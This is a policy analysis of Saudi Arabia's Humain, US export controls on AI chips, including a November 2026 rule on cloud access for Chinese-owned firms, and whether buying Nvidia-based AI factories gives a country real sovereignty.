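Until late 2026, companies headquartered in China could rent over the internet the same advanced chips that they needed a licence to buy. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that they needed the licence even when buying for a subsidiary in another country. BIS had taken the view in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

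A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, closes much of that gap. BIS (2026) said the rule is meant to stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau.

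"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores just under 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s, or a few hundred of the newest chips. Linked data centres count as one. The rule also applies when an owner changes the use of chips it already has. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

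The rule formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule and restores the older licence requirement for D:4 countries. It also adds one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the commerce secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

The new rule changes who Humain can sell to more than what it can buy, which already required licences and still does. The large customers it has named, including xAI, Amazon, Adobe and Nebius, are American or Dutch, so it may lose little business at first. But it wants to export tokens to the whole world, and Chinese technology companies would be natural customers for cheap computing power outside China. Humain can now serve them only on a small scale unless Washington agrees to more. Even a cloud as small as the one it opened in September could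 cross the threshold if Chinese companies rented most of it.

Humain will also have to find out who owns its customers, and perhaps who their customers are, since Nebius itself rents out computing power. The threat of "future export restrictions" is especially serious for a company that has to go back to the Commerce Department for almost every expansion.

### Saudi Arabia's share of the world's compute

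Saudi Arabia had 467 megawatts of data centres of all kinds in early 2026, up from 68 in 2021, according to official figures that Hancock cites. Most of the world's large AI projects are now planned on a bigger scale. Morales (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* that SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, was building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant for its own machines and adding 660,000 GPUs in 2026, which would bring its total to about 1.44 million. SpaceXAI is a Humain customer, and its purchases for that one year exceed Humain's three-year plan for two countries.

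The Emirates also have bigger plans, and Kahn notes that G42 had a head start on Humain in building large data centres. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres by satellite, projects 1,000 megawatts for Stargate UAE, a site for OpenAI. It counted no capacity running there as of a November 2025 image, and expected the first two buildings to be running by December 2026.

National shares are harder to measure because companies keep many sites secret. Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found that the United States had about 75% of the performance of the AI supercomputers they could identify, and China about 15%. Their data cover only a minority of the world's machines and predate the Gulf deals. According to Kahn, Humain aims to supply 6% of the world's AI computing power by 2034, which would put it third behind the United States and China. In the 2025 count,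 all other countries combined had about 10%.

So far, the Gulf deals have hardly changed where the world's compute is. If Humain and G42 build what they have planned, its location will change much more than who uses it. An American customer would take 60% of Humain's October addition, and xAI and Amazon were to be the main users of the largest earlier projects.

### The dispute over exports to the Gulf

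Diversion is the objection with the most evidence behind it, although that evidence comes from outside the Gulf. In November 2026 a GB300 rack, a cabinet of 72 GPUs, turned up in Shanghai. Its manufacturer, Gigabyte, said it had shipped the rack to Malaysia under licence in late 2025 as a sample (Voltgrid News, *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample*, 2026). Nobody has confirmed how it got to China. The case shows that a licence does not guarantee a machine will stay where it is meant to be, but one sample is much easier to lose than a building full of racks that inspectors can count.

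Humain's critics worry more about its connections. Kahn notes that Saudi Arabia has agreements with China on transferring defence technology, and that Aramco has spoken openly about using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Aramco now owns almost half of Humain. Running a Chinese model does not give China any chips, so this is a reason to check on Humain but does not prove that it would break the rules.

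Another objection concerns model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. If xAI trains Grok in Saudi Arabia, the weights will be stored there, on machines to which Saudi staff may have physical access. The Diffusion Rule (BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*) would have added export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the November 2026 rule removed those controls. Protection now depends on the companies' own security and on whatever the unpublished licence conditions require.

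Data centres in the Gulf are also within range of Iranian missiles and drones. An attack in 2019 on oil plants in the Eastern Province, where Humain planned its Dammam site, briefly halved Saudi oil output. Humain said in September 2026 that the war between the United States and Iran had not delayed its plans. That is weak evidence about the risk to a finished site, which holds billions of dollars of equipment and cannot be moved.

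Finally, Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, could use the chips for surveillance or censorship. The one ministry known to use Humain's Nvidia cloud uses it for ordinary administration, but Kahn reports that Humain designed its Arabic model to avoid politically sensitive topics. The Commerce Department's statement covers security and reporting but not how the Saudi state may use the chips at home. Tighter security would not prevent such misuse, since the user would be the licensed buyer.

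Supporters of the exports reply that the Gulf states will build AI data centres anyway, and that China would supply them if America refused. Soliman wants Washington to set clear standards now so that other countries choose American technology over Chinese. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* argues that the deals will bring Abu Dhabi and Riyadh closer to the United States if Washington enforces tight security. It also argues that the Gulf has spare electricity while American grids are reaching their limits. The claim about China is the weaker part of the case as long as Huawei's chips trail Blackwell, and a Gulf state that bought them might also lose its American customers.

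The argument about leverage has better support. Humain has promised to avoid Huawei, and the November 2026 rule restricts its choice of customers even for chips it already owns. Because AI chips age quickly, Humain will keep needing new ones, and Washington can block their sale. But this leverage gets harder to use as American companies move in, because once xAI or Amazon runs a large part of its business from Saudi Arabia, cutting off Humain's supply would hurt them too.

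## Does buying an AI factory make a country sovereign?

Humain would answer yes. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, presented new AI services in November 2026. *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027* (Alhamawi, 2026) reported that Humain "will own its entire stack" and will engineer, build and operate it in the kingdom. Critics of sovereign AI doubt that a company running on American chips can do this. Their objections vary in strength, and some apply more to Europe than to Saudi Arabia.

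### The seller's interest

When Huang told Britain to build its own infrastructure, Dale pointed out that it would consist largely of Nvidia's chips. He added that Nvidia profits as soon as it sells a GPU, while the companies that build data centres wait years for a return, which may never come if AI is a bubble. A government that buys an AI factory takes the same risk as those companies.

Lionel Laurent made a similar charge in a June 2025 Bloomberg Opinion column, republished by Advisor Perspectives. He found it ironic to call data centres sovereign when one American company supplied their hardware, and described what Europe was getting as "sovereignty-as-a-service". He also reported a counterargument from a panel he had moderated, that a national airline is national because of its flag and operations, whoever made the planes. Laurent suggested that airlines can worry less about who makes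 their planes because Airbus exists. An airline can turn from Boeing to a European supplier, but if Humain turns from Nvidia to AMD, the sale still needs a licence from the US government.

Nvidia can profit from a claim that is still true, just as a country may need power stations even though turbine makers gain from selling to them. Nvidia's interest is a better reason to doubt its advice on how much computing capacity a country should build and whether the country should own it. If every country builds enough for its own peak demand, they will need more chips in total than if they share.

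### How dependence moves

A more serious objection is that the purchase replaces one kind of dependence with another. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) tested this for Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*. They reviewed public announcements by Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, and looked less systematically at smaller companies that call their products sovereign. By June 2026 they had found Nvidia projects in 25 countries, counting only those that Nvidia or an official partner called an "AI factory".

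They concluded that the American products "often reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence" on the companies selling them. Products that span several layers of the AI stack can deepen that dependence, and Nvidia's include chips, networking, model-building software and its own models. The smaller companies also relied on foreign suppliers, even when they advertised a "full stack". Most of them used "sovereign" to describe where the system ran and under whose law, and the word had little to do with where its parts came from.

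The study is good evidence of what companies sell, but weaker evidence of how much control any one country gained, because it relies mainly on announcements and did not examine how the sites operate. HAI has taken money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one author consults for Google, but those companies are unlikely to have wanted these conclusions.

The simplest reason a country stays dependent is that it has to replace its chips. Dale expects AI chips to be outdated within a couple of years. An outdated GPU still works, but it uses more electricity per token than a new one. A ministry that checks business registrations can tolerate that for a long time, but an exporter of tokens will start losing customers. The US government can refuse a licence for the replacements, or revoke one before the chips ship. Kazakhstan has already faced long delays in getting its first supercomputer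 because of US controls on Nvidia's chips.

Software is another. Moving code away from CUDA has a cost, and some of Nvidia's software also carries a recurring fee. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of NeMo, Nvidia's toolkit for building and adapting models. Anyone can download it free, but using it in a commercial service requires a licence that starts at $4,500 per GPU per year. At that list price, licensing all 18,000 chips in the Riyadh announcement would cost $81 million a year.

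Maintenance gives the supplier some influence over chips it has already delivered. Dale found no evidence that Nvidia's chips have remote kill switches, but he thinks software locks or updates to drivers (the programs a computer uses to control its chips) could restrict the chips. A country could refuse the updates and keep its machines running, but it would miss fixes for security flaws.

A local site does give its owner real control in return. Meinhardt and colleagues found that most of the products they studied can keep government records and citizens' data inside the country. Many also give local developers their first access to GPUs, after years "at the back of the line". The operator decides who can log in, which jobs run first and what happens in an emergency. A ministry that rents AI from a data centre in Virginia could lose access within hours. If the machines are in Riyadh and Saudis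 run them, a foreign government can block the next delivery but would find it much harder to shut down the machines already installed.

How much of this control a country gets depends on who operates the site. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American law enforcement can obtain data that American technology companies hold, wherever they store it. France is trying to keep sensitive data out of the act's reach by having French companies run clouds built on American technology. The defence company Thales owns most of one such operator, S3NS, which uses Google's cloud software. Humain's own cloud resembles this arrangement more closely than the zone that Amazon is to install and manage in Riyadh does.

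### Self-sufficiency and the alternative

No purchase could satisfy Dale's strict definition of sovereignty. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a report from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, find full self-sufficiency "structurally infeasible for almost any country". AI depends on minerals, chipmaking equipment, cloud services and skilled people, each concentrated in a few places, and a shortage of any one affects all the others. Many of these things are also cheaper to produce at large scale, so a country that tries to produce everything itself will usually get worse products at higher prices.

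They sort countries by how many layers of the stack they lead in:

- **Broad leaders:** China leads in every layer, the United States in all but physical inputs such as minerals and energy, and the European Union in all but chips.
- **Stack builders:** the United Kingdom, India, Japan and South Korea lead in three to seven layers.
- **Layer specialists:** these lead in one or two layers. Taiwan is a specialist in chips and the United Arab Emirates in physical inputs.
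- **Other countries:** these are mostly starting to use AI and have no leading position yet.

Saudi Arabia is not among the leaders on Tanner and colleagues' chart. The ranking measures strength, not independence. Europe qualifies as a broad leader, even though they report that it imports more than 80% of its technology stack.

Their alternative is "managed interdependence", in which a government lists what it depends on at each layer and works out which of these dependencies it has the means to reduce. It then spreads its purchases over several suppliers and partners, and writes contracts and technical standards that make it easier to switch. They think most countries have the best chance of real control at the top of the stack, in applications suited to their own laws, languages and industries.

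Humain is already doing some of this. It now serves customers "in the Kingdom and beyond" with AMD chips and Cisco networking equipment, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). That protects Humain against shortages at Nvidia, but not against the US government restricting exports. Tanner and colleagues recommend diversifying chip manufacturing "across allied jurisdictions", but a Gulf state's ally here is the United States, which is also the government most able to cut off its supplies.

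Local ownership of AI infrastructure does not guarantee local control, as the Emirates show. Under a 2024 deal, G42 owns the physical infrastructure, while Microsoft operates it, provides the cloud services and carries out obligations under an agreement between the American and Emirati governments. The deal gave the Emirates advanced computing quickly, but it also gave Microsoft a say in many decisions about governance and security.

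### Control by the state

"Sovereign" may also mean that the state controls AI and its people do not. Yew and colleagues note that 16th-century European monarchs claimed sovereignty for themselves, while 18th-century revolutionaries claimed it for the people. Tanner and colleagues warn that more AI sovereignty could speed up the loss of rights in a country without democratic and transparent norms. Governments can invoke security to justify surveillance, censorship and filters on AI output.

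That general warning applies to Saudi Arabia. The king appoints the government, and the state controls both of Humain's owners. The PIF kept 51% of Humain after Aramco bought a stake (Blake, 2026, *Saudi Aramco Buys $2.6B Stake in HUMAIN*). Humain's Arabic model already avoids politically sensitive topics. None of this proves that the state uses Humain's chips for surveillance, but an ordinary Saudi would have little way to find out or object.

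The government presents its plans as economic policy. The communications ministry said its partnership with Humain, signed around the start of September 2026, was meant to help the AI sector grow and make the kingdom readier to use AI widely, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Communications Ministry, HUMAIN Sign Agreement to Strengthen Kingdom's AI Infrastructure* (2026). This is a reasonable case for investment, but it does not address who would check the state's use of the technology.

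A better defence is that refusing to sell the chips would not give Saudis more rights. Foreign companies in the kingdom also have to follow Saudi law, and a good Arabic model is useful to people whatever their government. OpenAI goes further in defending its Emirati project, arguing that working with non-democratic governments can help them become more liberal. There is little sign of that so far. A domestic AI system could leave Saudis worse off if it replaced foreign services that answer questions the state would prefer to avoid.

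### The comparison with oil

Saudi Arabia has struggled before for control of a technology that foreigners ran. Yew and colleagues compare Nvidia's sovereign AI posts from 2019 to 2025, and similar material from other technology companies, with how American and British oil companies acted in the Middle East in the 20th century.

Those companies worked under concessions, contracts that gave them exclusive rights to explore an area for oil. Aramco, then an American company, hired historians and political scientists to tell its story, called its work in Saudi Arabia a partnership and presented itself as indispensable to building a modern state. Nvidia also talks of partnership and national leadership. In Iran, a British company calculated the government's royalties with complicated formulas, which helped it keep control of the oil while appearing to settle a technical question.

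Producing states gradually won control through law and ownership. In 1962 a United Nations resolution declared that peoples and nations have "permanent sovereignty" over their natural resources, and governments used this principle to challenge the foreign companies' rights. New kinds of contract replaced the concessions in the 1970s, and some states, including Saudi Arabia, nationalised the companies.

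But ownership did not bring full control. Governments often knew too little about a company's operations to use their formal authority over it. The companies had trained local workers to run particular machines but kept engineering and research abroad, so the new owners still needed foreign experts.

Yew and colleagues conclude that governments buying AI should measure how much technology they absorb. After nationalisation, Aramco began scoring its suppliers on the training and salaries they gave Saudis and the research they did in the kingdom. A similar score for AI could separate skills that work only with one company's products from skills that transfer to others. Yew and colleagues also want contracts to record the data people produce when using AI, since a foreign supplier may gain from it even if the data never leaves the country.

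The lesson about skills applies to Humain, which is planning a learning platform called HUMAIN+ for everyone from students to executives, alongside the training that Nvidia promised in Riyadh. The number of certificates awarded would be a poor measure of independence if most of the courses taught people to operate Nvidia's tools.

The comparison works less well as a guide to taking control. A state that took over an oil field could leave the oil in the ground while it argued about terms and still use it afterwards. An AI factory loses value every year even when idle, and whoever takes it over still has to buy the next generation of chips from abroad. The main payments also go in the opposite direction, since oil companies paid royalties to the host state, while the host of an AI factory pays Nvidia. Yew and colleagues acknowledge part of the difference, noting that oil companies came for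 a resource the host already had, whereas AI companies offer to supply one.

Electricity is the part of an AI factory that most resembles oil. Foreign AI companies come to Saudi Arabia for power and land, and the kingdom could change the terms after they have built there. This gives it some leverage over them, though less than it had over oil companies, because an AI company can put its next data centre in any country with spare power.

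### Humain layer by layer

Humain has the most complicated mix of owners at the model layer. Its products grew out of ALLaM, an Arabic language model, and now include Humain Chat, the Horizon computers and Humain One, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). ALLaM is the nearest thing Humain has to a national model. For a more powerful model, Humain commissioned humain-m3 from the Chinese company MiniMax, which delivered it in September 2026, according to TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026).

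An AI-written brief, DoNews' *沙特HUMAIN发布阿拉伯语大模型humain-m3* (2026), says that MiniMax based humain-m3 on its own M3 model and trained it on a very large body of text originally written in Arabic. The model had the highest average score on seven public tests of Arabic. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China's MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) describes the project as a sign that the kingdom is deepening its AI ties with China while it pursues American partners. Humain's promise to avoid Huawei covers equipment, so the company can still buy Chinese models. But if MiniMax rented Humain's American chips to train the next model, that use could count towards the limit in the November 2026 export rule.

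Humain planned to release humain-m3's weights later, which would let anyone run and adapt the model. The Datatech Times' *HUMAIN and Reflection AI partner on Saudi sovereign deployment* (2026) reports that Humain also agreed to host open-weight models from the American developer Reflection AI. Humain promised an open-weight model with 3 trillion parameters for December. Nvidia offers governments its open Nemotron models as a starting point for national ones. Humain could keep using its copy of any of these models after a dispute with the developer, but it would have no claim on the next version.

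| Layer | Who controls it | Who could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | The Saudi state | No foreign supplier, though an attack could interrupt it |
| Site | Humain at its own sites; Amazon is to manage its zone | Amazon could leave its zone |
| Chips | Humain runs those in its cloud; American companies design them | Washington could block new ones |
| Software | Mostly Nvidia and AMD | Either could stop updates; installed versions would still run |
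| Models | Humain for ALLaM; outside developers for most others | Developers could withhold new versions |
| Data | Humain's customers, under Saudi law | American operators could have to hand data to US authorities |
| Staff | Humain and the foreign operators each manage their own | Foreign specialists could leave |
| Customers | American companies lead the largest projects | Tenants could leave; Washington can restrict Chinese ones |
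| Governing law | Riyadh for the site; Washington for the chips | Either government could change its rules |

By this test, Humain does not own its entire stack. The kingdom's control is strongest over energy and land, fairly strong over the data in Humain's own cloud, and weakest over new chips.

If Washington stopped all new shipments, the Ministry of Commerce could keep checking registrations and looking for fraud with the chips and models Humain already had. Capacity would gradually shrink as chips broke, and old software would become less secure. The export business would suffer sooner, because Humain could neither expand nor offer customers the newest machines. American tenants might have to leave if Washington also stopped them from doing business there.

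### Domestic use and renting to foreigners

One side of Humain's business contributes to sovereignty because a Saudi company decides what to run, though the chips are American. With AMD, Humain sells "AI in a Box", a ready-made system for Saudi companies that are just starting to use AI, in industries including oil and gas, finance and manufacturing. Arab News' *Humain, AMD Launch 'AI in a Box' to expand enterprise AI access* (2026) says that buyers can use AI without investing in huge data centres.

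When Humain rents computing power to an American AI company, the tenant decides how to use it. Saudi Arabia gains income and some experience of running large sites, and the tenants have a reason to oppose a US cut-off. The kingdom does not gain the tenant's models or the right to use the rented machines in an emergency. If it took either anyway, Humain would probably lose its licences and its other foreign customers.

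The domestic side may not need to be large. The October plan would add about 12,000 GPUs to Humain's own cloud. Isambard-AI, which Dale described in 2025 as Britain's most powerful supercomputer, had 5,000. Some of the cloud's customers will be foreign, but even half of the new GPUs would give Saudi ministries, universities and companies more than Isambard-AI has. Most of the gigawatts Humain plans to build therefore make sense only as an export business.
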